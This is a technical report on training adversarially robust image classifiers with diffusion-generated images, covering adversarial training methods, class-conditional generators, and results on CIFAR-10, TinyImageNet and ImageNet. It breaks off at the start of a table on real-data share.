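# Diffusion-generated training data for adversarially robust TinyImageNet and ImageNet classifiers

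## Adversarial training and the generated-data recipe on small images

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. With most classifiers, anyone who has access to the network can compute a faint pattern that changes its answer when added to a picture, even though the picture looks the same to a person. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist such attacks, lists an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of unmodified test images correctly and 0.0% of them under attack. The images come from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes (airplane, cat, truck and so on). Much of the research on adversarial examples starts with this collection.

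The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on images altered to fool it. This requires much more data than ordinary training. Since 2021, researchers have generated some of that data with diffusion models, the models behind many AI image tools. On small images, the added data raised accuracy under attack by roughly four to nine percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, a 2021 attempt gained less than one point, though later attempts gained more. Possible explanations for the small initial gain include the number of classes and the few images in each, flaws in the generated images, too few of them, and classifiers too small to make use of them.

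### The attacker's budget

An attacker who could change an image without limit could always fool the classifier, so researchers set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed. Under the usual ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to each colour value of each pixel. These values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower all of them at once by up to 8 levels each. Some papers also test the ℓ2 norm, which limits the overall length of the perturbation, but scores under the two norms are not directly comparable.

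A classifier's clean accuracy is the percentage of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that it still classifies correctly when an attacker can alter each one within the perturbation budget.

### Adversarial training

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in 2018, as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

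$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ its output on image $x$ with perturbation δ added, $y$ the correct label, and $\mathcal{L}$ the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights so that even this perturbation does little harm.

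Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats a small step:

$$x_{k} = \Pi\Big(x_{k-1} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_{k-1}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which each pixel value should change to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every pixel value moves by the same amount η, and Π clips the result to the budget and the valid pixel range. The usual CIFAR-10 setting takes ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network for every image in every batch. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, put the total computation at around nine times that of ordinary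 training.

Many of the strongest results use a variant, TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019. It splits the objective into a clean part and a stability part:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the unmodified image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's predicted probabilities move when the attacker replaces $x$ with $x'$, and β sets its weight in the loss. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) tried several values of β on CIFAR-10 in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Raising β from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 92.46% to 91.12% and raised robust accuracy from 62.32% to 63.35%. Both accuracies were lower at 8 than at 5.

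### Measuring robust accuracy

A weak attack inflates the score by missing adversarial examples. The field's standard is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. It needs no tuning. Two of the attacks are PGD variants that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses. A third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, and the fourth, Square, uses only the network's outputs, without gradients. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

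In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) reported one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy after each attack in AutoAttack. Accuracy was 63.53% after the first PGD variant and 60.73% after the second, and the remaining two attacks did not lower it further. For their headline figures, they combined AutoAttack's PGD variants with the MultiTargeted attack and reported the lower of that score and the plain AutoAttack score. The two protocols differ by at most 0.13 points on their CIFAR-10 models, so their results can reasonably be compared with those of later papers.

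AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robustness, which is sometimes loose. One RobustBench entry has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to that defence. Defences that add random noise at test time are also hard to evaluate, because the noise makes gradients unreliable. RobustBench excludes them because adaptive attacks often break them, as Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*.

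### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training overfits when it makes many passes over the same images, which ordinary training usually tolerates. Past a certain point, typically soon after the first cut in the learning rate, robust accuracy falls on the test set while it keeps rising on the training set. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described this robust overfitting in 2020.

Wang and colleagues measured robust overfitting on WRN-28-10, a WideResNet with 28 layers and 36 million weights that is the common test bed in this literature. They trained it for 400 epochs, or passes, on the real CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 54.37% in epoch 91 and fell to 45.29% by the end of training, when it was nearly 60 points below robust accuracy on the training images. The standard remedy is early stopping, in which researchers hold back some training images, check robust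 accuracy on them during training, and keep the best version of the network.

More training data raises peak robust accuracy, which early stopping only preserves. At the time of Gowal and colleagues' paper, the best CIFAR-10 model scored 57.14% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 65.87% with additional real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. Researchers still argue about the cause of robust overfitting, but this gap fits the common view that 50,000 images are too few. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive material, which gave researchers another reason to look for data elsewhere.

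### The generated-data recipe

A diffusion model learns to estimate clean images from real images with random noise added. The amount of noise during training ranges from a trace to enough to hide the image completely. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Ideally, the result resembles the training images as a group without copying any one of them.

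Gowal and colleagues built extra training data this way, and Wang and colleagues later followed much the same procedure with a better generator. In order:

1. Train a diffusion model on the classifier's own training set, which for CIFAR-10 means 50,000 images. No outside photographs enter.
2. Sample a pool of images many times larger than the training set, and give each one a label. Gowal and colleagues had an ordinary, non-robust classifier assign the labels; Wang and colleagues requested a class for each image, so that the label came with it.
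3. Fill each training batch partly with real images and partly with images from the pool.
4. Train a new classifier adversarially on these batches, perturbing real and generated images alike.

Gowal and colleagues write the whole as a weighted sum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}+\delta),\tilde{y}\big)\Big]$$

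Here $\tilde{x}$ is the generated image and $\tilde{y}$ is the label from step 2. The mixing factor α, or real share, is the fraction of each batch that comes from the real training set. At α = 1 the formula reduces to plain adversarial training, and at α = 0 the classifier trains only on generated images.

The best share of real images is low. Wang and colleagues settled on 0.3 for a pool of one million generated CIFAR-10 images and 0.2 for larger pools. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), used a pool of 50 million generated images to train a vision transformer, which uses attention instead of convolution. Under a 40-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack, the network scored 56.85% with only real images, 73.77% with a real share of 0.1, and 73.56% with no real images, so for this network the pool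 could nearly replace the real images used to produce it.

Wang and colleagues keep each CIFAR-10 epoch at 50,000 images regardless of the size of the generated pool, so a larger pool takes more compute to generate but not to train on. At a real share of 0.3, each epoch contains 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images. Over 400 epochs, the classifier trains on each real image about 120 times, rather than the 400 times it would without generated data, and on each of a million generated images about 14 times.

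### Results on small images, 2021 to 2023

The CIFAR-10 results used as a reference for larger images are a few years old. Both use WRN-28-10 and ε = 8/255. Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 54.44% without generated images to 60.73% with one million images from DDPM, a 2020 diffusion model, a gain of 6.3 points. Wang and colleagues used one million images from EDM, a 2022 successor, and raised it from 54.37% to 63.35%, a gain of 9.0 points.

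SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, followed the same pattern with smaller gains. Gowal and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 56.83% to 60.90% with a million DDPM images. Wang and colleagues reached 61.85% with a million EDM images and 64.01% with 50 million, but the 50-million-image run also trained for twice as many epochs, so the final two points cannot be attributed to the larger pool alone.

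Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the pool while holding the network and the 400 epochs fixed. Their AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 separate two benefits of generated data:

| Generated images | Robust accuracy at the best epoch | Robust accuracy at the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
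| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting nearly disappears at 500,000 images. Peak accuracy rises by more than eight points up to that size, then by less than two over the next hundredfold increase. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the network's limited capacity, and their other runs partly support this. The same WRN-28-10 reached 67.31% with 20 million images when trained for 2,400 epochs with larger batches, and WRN-70-16, with 267 million weights, reached 70.69% with 50 million images. Gowal and colleagues had found a similar dependence on network size with 100 million DDPM images, where ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, WRN-28-10 63.38% and WRN-70-16 66.10%. A classifier benefits from a large pool only if it is big enough and trains for long enough.

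Even poor generated images can improve robustness on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled a million extremely blurry images from it. Adding these to training at a real share of 0.8 raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Wang and colleagues cut EDM's sampling to five steps, which produced images with a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 35.54. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones in a network's feature space, and lower is closer. The classifier trained with these images reached 57.78% robust accuracy, more than three points above the one trained without generated images. With 20 steps, FID fell to 1.82 and robust accuracy rose to 63.35%.

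FID is a less dependable guide to robust accuracy when comparing different kinds of generator. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison, StyleGAN2, a non-diffusion generator, had a better FID than DDPM (2.57 against 3.15), but training on its images gave lower robust accuracy (58.17% against 60.73%). To see whether variety explained the difference, they found each generated image's nearest neighbour among equal numbers of training images, test images and other generated images. An ideal generator would split the neighbours evenly between the three sets. DDPM came closest to this, with StyleGAN2 slightly behind. BigGAN, an older generator, raised robust accuracy to only 55.99%. For its images, 70% of the nearest neighbours were other BigGAN images, a sign that the samples were either too alike or far from the real data.

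Label errors did less damage than one might expect. When Gowal and colleagues labelled the DDPM pool with a classifier that had only 74.47% test accuracy, WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15%. Their theory allows for some trade-offs of this kind. If labels are accurate, a classifier of unlimited capacity needs only a generator that has some chance of producing images from every region of the real distribution, and that produces no images within the attacker's budget of a real image with a different label. A classifier of limited capacity also needs the generated images to follow the real distribution closely. CIFAR-10 is an easy test of this, because a network with 36 million weights is large for ten classes of tiny images.

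The highest CIFAR-10 figure has since risen to 74.97%, which Wu and colleagues reached in 2025 with a larger vision transformer, 50 million EDM images and 10,000 epochs. In 2026, Stalder and colleagues reached 74.32%, or 73.00% under a version of AutoAttack that accounts for the random noise their defence adds at test time.

### How the datasets compare

TinyImageNet and ImageNet differ from CIFAR-10 in several ways, so it is hard to attribute a smaller gain to any one difference.

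| Dataset | Resolution (pixels) | Classes | Training images | Images per class | Usual ε (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 8/255 |
| SVHN | 32 × 32 | 10 | 73,257 | about 7,300 | 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 | 100,000 | 500 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | usually 224 × 224 | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | about 1,280 | 4/255 |

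ImageNet has about a quarter as many images per class as CIFAR-10, but more than twice as many as TinyImageNet or CIFAR-100. Its images are also much larger, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Gowal and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the amount of data that robust training requires grows polynomially with the number of values per image.

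The last column matters when comparing robust accuracies. Huang and colleagues report that a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million generated images correctly classifies 88.38% of CIFAR-10 test images under attack at ε = 2/255 and 67.31% at 8/255. Only the attack budget differs between the two figures. An ImageNet score at 4/255 can therefore exceed a TinyImageNet score at 8/255, even though ImageNet has five times as many classes, and the difference is little evidence of which classifier is more robust. A fair test of generated data compares training with and without the extra images on the same dataset, at the same ε and under the same attack.

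## How a class-conditional diffusion model makes labelled images at 64 and 256 pixels

"Goldfish" is one of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet and one of the 1,000 in ImageNet. To add goldfish images to a training set, a researcher gives a generator the number of that class, has it turn random noise into an image, and stores the image with the label "goldfish". A generator that accepts a class label is called class-conditional. The CIFAR-10 experiments did not need one, because an ordinary classifier can sort small images into ten classes with few errors. Sorting is harder with 200 or 1,000 classes, so it is more useful to generate images whose labels are chosen in advance.

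### From a class label to an image

The core of the generator is a neural network that receives a noisy image and predicts the noise in it. During training, the noisy image is a known mixture:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,n$$

Here $x_0$ is a real image, $n$ is random Gaussian noise of the same size, and $a_t$ sets how much of the image remains at noise level $t$, from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). Papers usually write the noise as ε, but this report uses ε for the attacker's budget. The network predicts the noise as $n_\theta(x_t, t, y)$, where $y$ is the class label, and training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and the true noise.

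The label enters as a vector, which the network learns separately for each class. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, combine it with a vector for the noise level and feed both into every residual block of the network through a layer called adaptive group normalisation:

$$\mathrm{AdaGN}(h) = s \cdot \mathrm{GroupNorm}(h) + b$$

GroupNorm brings the block's intermediate values, $h$, to a standard range. A linear layer computes the scale $s$ and the shift $b$ from the class and noise-level vectors. Changing the requested class from teapot to goldfish therefore strengthens some features and weakens others throughout the network. On 128-pixel ImageNet images, this method gave an FID of 13.06, compared with 15.08 for adding the vectors to $h$ instead.

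Each sampling step consists of three operations:

1. The network predicts the noise in the current image, given the label.
2. The sampler removes that noise to get an estimate of the finished picture, $\hat{x}_0 = \big(x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,n_\theta\big)/\sqrt{a_t}$.
3. It mixes the estimate with slightly less noise than before, $x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\,n_\theta$.

The early estimates are blurry because many different goldfish pictures are compatible with almost pure noise, and they sharpen as the noise level falls. This sampler, DDIM, is deterministic, so the same starting noise and label always give the same picture. The older DDPM sampler adds fresh noise at every step and usually needs more steps.

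EDM, by Tero Karras and colleagues, uses Heun's method, which evaluates the network twice per step and averages the two directions to keep each step closer to the ideal path. Wang and colleagues isolated the sampler's effect by running DDIM and EDM's full sampler on the same unconditional CIFAR-10 network. With about the same generation time, EDM's sampler cut FID from 10.06 to 2.98 and raised robust accuracy from 60.53% to 61.46%. Changing the sampler can therefore provide part of the benefit of a better diffusion model without retraining.

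### Guidance

A class-conditional generator sometimes produces a vague or atypical goldfish. Guidance pushes each sampling step further toward the requested class. Dhariwal and Nichol did this with a second network, a classifier trained on noisy images. Their sampler normally draws the next image from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance Σ. Classifier guidance shifts the mean:

$$\mu \;\rightarrow\; \mu + w\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x}\log p(y\,|\,x)$$

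The gradient gives the direction of change in the image that raises the classifier's probability for class $y$, and the guidance weight $w$ sets how far the image moves in that direction. A higher weight usually makes the generated goldfish images more recognisable but less varied.

This update closely resembles an adversarial attack, since it also moves an image along a classifier's gradient. That could be a problem for robust training. Gowal and colleagues, whose theory rules out adversarial images in the pool, argue that random sampling is unlikely to produce them, but classifier guidance is not plain random sampling. Dhariwal and Nichol do report that they could increase the guidance weight by an order of magnitude without getting adversarial examples.

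Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans removed the need for a second network in 2022 with classifier-free guidance, which is now the usual method. They drop the label from a random fraction of the training examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a label. At each sampling step, the generator makes both predictions and extrapolates from one through the other:

$$\hat{n} = n_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\,n_\theta(x_t,t,y) - n_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\,\big]$$

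- $x_t$ is the current noisy image and $t$ its noise level.
- $y$ is the requested class, and ∅ is a placeholder that means "no label".
- $n_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction.
- $w$ is the guidance weight.
- $\hat{n}$ is the guided prediction, which replaces $n_\theta$ in the sampling step.

At $w = 0$ the generator ignores the label, and at $w = 1$ it samples from the ordinary class-conditional model. Guidance in the usual sense means $w > 1$. Some papers write $1 + w$ in place of $w$, so that a weight of zero means no guidance. The term in brackets replaces the extra classifier because, by Bayes' rule, $\log p(y|x_t)$ equals $\log p(x_t|y) - \log p(x_t)$ plus a constant, and the two noise predictions estimate the gradients of those two terms, up to a common negative factor.

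### Which generators the robust-training studies used

Gowal and colleagues used two ImageNet diffusion models from Dhariwal and Nichol, a 64-pixel model for TinyImageNet and a 256-pixel model for ImageNet. TinyImageNet's 200 classes are a subset of ImageNet's, so they requested only those classes from the 64-pixel model. They list the TinyImageNet generator as a class-conditional StyleGAN2 in one footnote, but as the diffusion model in another footnote, the main text and the relevant figure caption, so the StyleGAN2 footnote is probably a mistake. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) also works with ImageNet at 64 pixels, and cites an earlier diffusion model by Nichol and Dhariwal.

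For TinyImageNet, Wang and colleagues replaced the 64-pixel model with EDM. They trained one version on TinyImageNet alone and also used one that EDM's creators had trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet version keeps Dhariwal and Nichol's network design and mainly changes the training and the sampler. For ImageNet at 256 pixels, Huang and colleagues generated four million images with LightningDiT, a diffusion transformer from 2025.

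These papers describe their sampling settings only in part:

| Study and dataset | Generator | Sampler | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, TinyImageNet | Dhariwal and Nichol's model, 64 pixels | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gowal and colleagues, ImageNet | Dhariwal and Nichol's model, 256 pixels | Not stated | Not stated |
| Wang and colleagues, TinyImageNet | EDM, 64 pixels | EDM's sampler, 40 steps | Not stated |
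| Huang and colleagues, ImageNet | LightningDiT, 256 pixels | Not stated | Not stated |

When a paper doesn't report whether it used guidance, we can sometimes guess from the generator. EDM's original sampling code has no guidance option, so Wang and colleagues' images are probably unguided. LightningDiT's published recipe does use guidance, and Huang and colleagues may have kept it. Dhariwal and Nichol's models work with or without the extra classifier, so the 2021 images could be guided or unguided. The omission matters because two pools of images from the same generator can differ a good deal in variety if their guidance weights differ. Guidance may be one reason two ImageNet studies report different gains, but readers cannot check this.

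### Why LightningDiT works in a compressed space

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values, 16 times as many as a 64-pixel image. Running a large network on all of them at every sampling step takes a lot of compute, much of it spent on fine texture that has little to do with the class. One alternative is to generate a small image and enlarge it with a second diffusion model. Dhariwal and Nichol also tried this, which improved their 256-pixel FID from 4.59 to 3.94.

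In latent diffusion, an encoder network first compresses each training image into a small grid of numbers, its latent representation, and a decoder network learns to turn the grid back into pixels. The diffusion model trains only on these grids. To generate a goldfish, it starts from a grid of noise and removes the noise step by step, using the label "goldfish". The decoder then turns the finished grid into a picture in a single pass. LightningDiT's grid has 16 by 16 positions with 32 numbers each, or 8,192 values in total, which is fewer than in a 64-pixel image.

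The compression loses some detail. Storing more numbers at each grid position lets the decoder reconstruct images more faithfully, but makes the grids harder for a diffusion model to learn. *Reconstruction vs. Generation* (Yao, 2025) reduced this trade-off by training the encoder to produce grids that resemble the features of a pretrained vision model. With this encoder, LightningDiT reached an FID of 2.11 on 256-pixel ImageNet after 64 epochs, converging more than 21 times faster than the original diffusion transformer, and eventually reached 1.35.

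This design has two side effects for robust training. The decoder supplies the finest pixel detail in every generated image, so any systematic flaw in its textures would appear across the whole pool, at the same fine scale as a perturbation of 4/255. The pretrained vision model learned largely from photographs outside ImageNet, so a little external data also reaches the pool indirectly. This matters less in Huang and colleagues' main experiments, because the classifiers there already start from a network pretrained on outside images.

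### From 256 pixels to a 224-pixel input

Huang and colleagues evaluate at ImageNet's usual 224 by 224 pixels and do not describe how they convert their 256-pixel images. Common practice is to treat generated images like photographs. During training, the data loader crops a region of random size and position, resizes it to 224 by 224, and sometimes mirrors it. For testing, it scales the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224-pixel square, or 77% of the area if the image is square. The attack comes after this step, so its budget of 4/255 applies to the pixels the classifier receives.

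If Huang and colleagues followed this practice, their generated images lost some sharpness compared with real ones. Many ImageNet photographs measure about 500 by 375 pixels, so a random crop with a quarter of the area is about 217 pixels wide and needs almost no enlargement. The same crop from a 256-pixel generated image is 128 pixels wide, and the loader must enlarge it 1.75 times. A 64-pixel generator avoids this problem on TinyImageNet because its output is already the right size.

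### Pseudo-labels and conditioning labels

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, Gowal and colleagues used unconditional diffusion models, which generate images without taking a class label as input. Their non-robust classifier then assigned each image a label, called a pseudo-label. The quality of these labels depends on the classifier, which scored 95.68% on real CIFAR-10 test images but only 79.98% on CIFAR-100, with a tenth as many classes as ImageNet.

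A class-conditional generator removes the need to train a classifier to label the images. Wang and colleagues used the requested class as the label on all their datasets. Gowal and colleagues did the same on TinyImageNet but do not say where their ImageNet labels came from. Requesting images by class also makes it easy to balance the classes. A million images spread evenly over TinyImageNet's 200 classes gives 5,000 per class, ten times the number of real images. The labels can still be wrong, since the generator may produce an empty bowl when the requested class is goldfish.

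Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, using a million images from each kind of EDM generator. At 20 sampling steps, training on the class-conditional images gave 63.35% robust accuracy, and training on the unconditional images with pseudo-labels gave 62.45%. The class-conditional images gave higher robust accuracy at all eight step counts they tried, by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

This comparison changes the images as well as the labels, because the class-conditional generator also has a slightly better FID (1.82 against 1.96 at 20 steps). But FID does not explain the whole difference. With only 10 steps, the class-conditional generator's FID is 2.48, worse than the unconditional generator's at 20 steps, yet its images gave 62.81%. That lead of 0.36 points is about three times the standard deviation that Wang and colleagues found when they repeated one training run five times.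 Better labels are a plausible reason for the lead, but isolating their effect would require testing both kinds of label on the same images.

### Filtering by classifier score

Both kinds of pool contain poor images, and a classifier can help remove them. To build a CIFAR-10 pool of one million images, Wang and colleagues generated five million, 500,000 per class, scored each with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top 20% in each class. For unconditional images, the score was the classifier's highest confidence in any class. The paper does not specify whether they used the same score for class-conditional images. That score would remove blurry pictures but keep a sharp picture of the wrong animal, which a score based on the requested class would remove.

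They did not filter pools larger than one million, nor any of the images for SVHN or TinyImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 results suggest that skipping the filter did little harm. The filtered million gave 63.35%, and an unfiltered pool of five million gave 64.05% with the same network, number of epochs and share of real images. Keeping all five million generated images therefore seems better than keeping the best fifth. These results don't show whether a filtered million beats a random million.

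Sehwag and colleagues compared selection with random sampling, using a different score. They trained a network to tell generated images from real ones under adversarial attack, and favoured the generated images it scored as least synthetic. On CIFAR-10, this improved robust accuracy by an average of 0.2 to 0.5 points, depending on the attack norm. Filtering for typical images can also reduce variety, as strong guidance does, because unusual poses and backgrounds tend to score low.

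### What a wrong label does in adversarial training

In Wang and colleagues' TinyImageNet run with the ImageNet generator, each training batch holds 512 images, of which 20% are real. That is about 102 real images and 410 generated ones. On average, two of the generated images are labelled "goldfish".

Suppose an image labelled "goldfish" actually shows a jellyfish. In ordinary training, the network learns a wrong answer for that one picture, and a large network can memorise it as an isolated exception. Standard adversarial training uses the loss at the worst point within the perturbation budget. The attack searches for the perturbation that makes "goldfish" least likely, which often means strengthening the jellyfish features, and the network is then trained to answer "goldfish" for the altered picture. Because the loss is no higher anywhere else within the budget, the network learns the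 wrong answer for the whole region around the image. That region is much harder to memorise as an exception, and it may conflict with real jellyfish images nearby.

TRADES reduces this effect because the label appears only in its clean term. The attack maximises the stability term, so it no longer works directly against the label. A wrong label still does harm, because the stability term trains the network to extend its prediction for the unmodified image to perturbed versions.

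Wrong labels appear to do moderate damage. In Gowal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs with a much less accurate labelling classifier, which used TRADES, robust accuracy was 2.6 points lower for WRN-28-10 and 3.8 points lower for the larger WRN-70-16. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the other classes, may also help because it trains the model to be less certain. Wang and colleagues gained 0.5 points from it with generated data, but did not test whether wrong labels were the reason.

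These results may understate the risk on ImageNet, because Gowal and colleagues switched there to standard adversarial training, which exposes the network to the full effect of a wrong label. But they took 80% of each batch from real images, so wrong labels on generated images could affect at most a fifth of the training data. Wang and colleagues used TRADES on TinyImageNet, as did Huang and colleagues on ImageNet.

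## TinyImageNet: the gain depends on what the generator was trained on

Wang and colleagues trained the same classifier on TinyImageNet with each of two pools of generated images. One pool came from an EDM diffusion model trained only on TinyImageNet's 100,000 training images, and the other from an EDM model trained on all of ImageNet, about 1.28 million images. Compared with training on real images alone, the first pool raised robust accuracy by 1.84 points and the second by 9.74. Two years earlier, Gowal and colleagues had gained 5.10 points with an older diffusion model, also trained on ImageNet.

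### Four results with one classifier

All four runs below use WRN-28-10 and ε = 8/255, and each pool contains one million images.

| Generator and its training set | Reported by | Real share | Batch size | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gowal and colleagues | 1 | 512 | 400 | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| EDM, TinyImageNet only | Wang and colleagues | 0.4 | 512 | 400 | 53.62% | 23.40% |
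| DDPM, all of ImageNet | Gowal and colleagues | 0.3 | 1,024 | 800 | 60.95% | 26.66% |
| EDM, all of ImageNet | Wang and colleagues | 0.2 | 512 | 400 | 65.19% | 31.30% |

The batch sizes and epochs come from Wang and colleagues, and those for the DDPM run may be wrong. At 100,000 images per epoch, its 800 epochs would total 80 million training images, twice as many as in either EDM run. But in their appendix, Gowal and colleagues describe a general setup of 19,000 steps with 1,024 images each, or about 20 million images, and give no separate schedule for TinyImageNet. Their DDPM classifier may therefore have trained on either twice or half as many images as Wang and colleagues' EDM classifiers.

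Papers on TinyImageNet usually test on its 10,000 validation images, 50 per class, because the official test images have no labels, as *Dynamic Flows on Curved Space Generated by Labeled Data* (2023) notes. With 10,000 images, each robust accuracy in the table has a sampling error of 0.4 to 0.5 points, so even the 1.84-point gain is unlikely to be chance. That gain is also respectable for this dataset. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), which proposes a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, reports a new best result on TinyImageNet with an improvement of 1.03 points under AutoAttack.

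Much of the gain in the best row comes from higher clean accuracy. Without generated images, 41.8% of the test images that the classifier gets right are still right under attack. If that proportion had stayed the same while clean accuracy rose to 65.19%, robust accuracy would have risen to 27.3%, and that rise is more than half of the actual improvement. The rest comes from the proportion rising to 48.0%. The DDPM images raised it only to 43.7%, about the same as the TinyImageNet EDM images (43.6%), so their advantage over those EDM images comes almost entirely from higher clean accuracy.

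### Where the 9.74 points come from

A generator trained only on TinyImageNet's own images accounts for 1.84 points of the 9.74-point gain, or 19%. This figure is approximate because Wang and colleagues took the baseline from Gowal and colleagues instead of running their own. The two teams used different code, and Wang and colleagues chose a TRADES weight of β = 8 for TinyImageNet and smoothed the labels. The two setups give nearly the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without generated images (54.37% and 54.44%), but nobody has shown that they also agree on TinyImageNet.

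The other 7.90 points are the gap between the two EDM runs. This is the cleanest comparison in the table because both runs use the same classifier, batch size and number of epochs, but they still differ in three ways.

The ImageNet generator was trained on about 1,280 photographs per class, whereas TinyImageNet has 500. For TinyImageNet's 200 classes, that makes roughly 256,000 photographs instead of 100,000. The generator was also trained on about a million photographs of the other 800 ImageNet classes, which may have helped it with features that many classes share, such as fur, water and foliage.

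Image quality depends partly on the extra photographs, since more training data usually makes a generator better. It also depends on the generator's size and training time, which may differ between the two versions. Wang and colleagues report FIDs for their CIFAR-100 and SVHN generators but not for their TinyImageNet generator, so readers can't tell how much worse its images were.

Wang and colleagues used a real share of 0.4 with the TinyImageNet generator and 0.2 with the ImageNet generator. At 0.4, the classifier trains on each real image about 160 times and on each generated image about 24 times. At 0.2, it trains on them about 80 and 32 times. This difference probably matters little, because robust accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points when they compared real shares of 0.2 and 0.3 on CIFAR-10 with five million generated images.

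The DDPM result helps to weigh the first two explanations. DDPM is the older method, and on CIFAR-10, where both generators train on the same 50,000 images, EDM's images give a robust accuracy 2.6 points higher. On TinyImageNet, however, images from DDPM trained on ImageNet give a robust accuracy 3.26 points higher than images from EDM trained on TinyImageNet. Unless the uncertain training schedule explains this difference, the larger training set more than made up for the older method. The method matters too, since EDM leads DDPM by 4.64 points when both are trained on ImageNet.

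Properly separating the effect of a generator's training data from the effect of its quality would require training generators of the same size, for the same length of time, on increasing numbers of photographs. Oehri, Ebert and colleagues (2024) did something close to this on TinyImageNet in *GenFormer*, but with ordinary rather than adversarial training. They trained EDM on 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training images, generated 100,000 images from each version, and added them to the real images that version was trained on. Small vision transformers trained on 5% of the real images plus generated ones made fewer errors than those trained on 10% of the real images alone, and 10% plus generated images likewise did better than 20% alone. But none of these combinations did as well as training on half or more of the real images.

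In this experiment, adding generated images helped more than doubling a small set of real images, but far less than increasing it tenfold. Even this overstates the benefit of the generated images, because adding 100,000 images to 5,000 also makes each epoch 21 times as long. When Oehri and colleagues tested longer training on CIFAR-10, training for 1,350 epochs instead of 300 cut one transformer's error from 10.5% to 5.5% without any generated images. The same number of steps on a mix of real and generated images cut it to 3.3%, so longer training alone provided 5.0 of the 7.2 percentage points. This caveat does not apply to the main table, because robust overfitting means that adversarial training benefits much less from extra epochs on the same images.

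The gain from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet is still surprisingly small. CIFAR-100 also has 500 training images per class, and a generator trained only on those images raised robust accuracy there by nearly seven points.

### Robust accuracy against real share

Gowal and colleagues varied the real share on TinyImageNet from 0 to 1, using the DDPM images. They plot the full curve but give the values of only two points:

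| Real share | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (real images only) | 21.56% |
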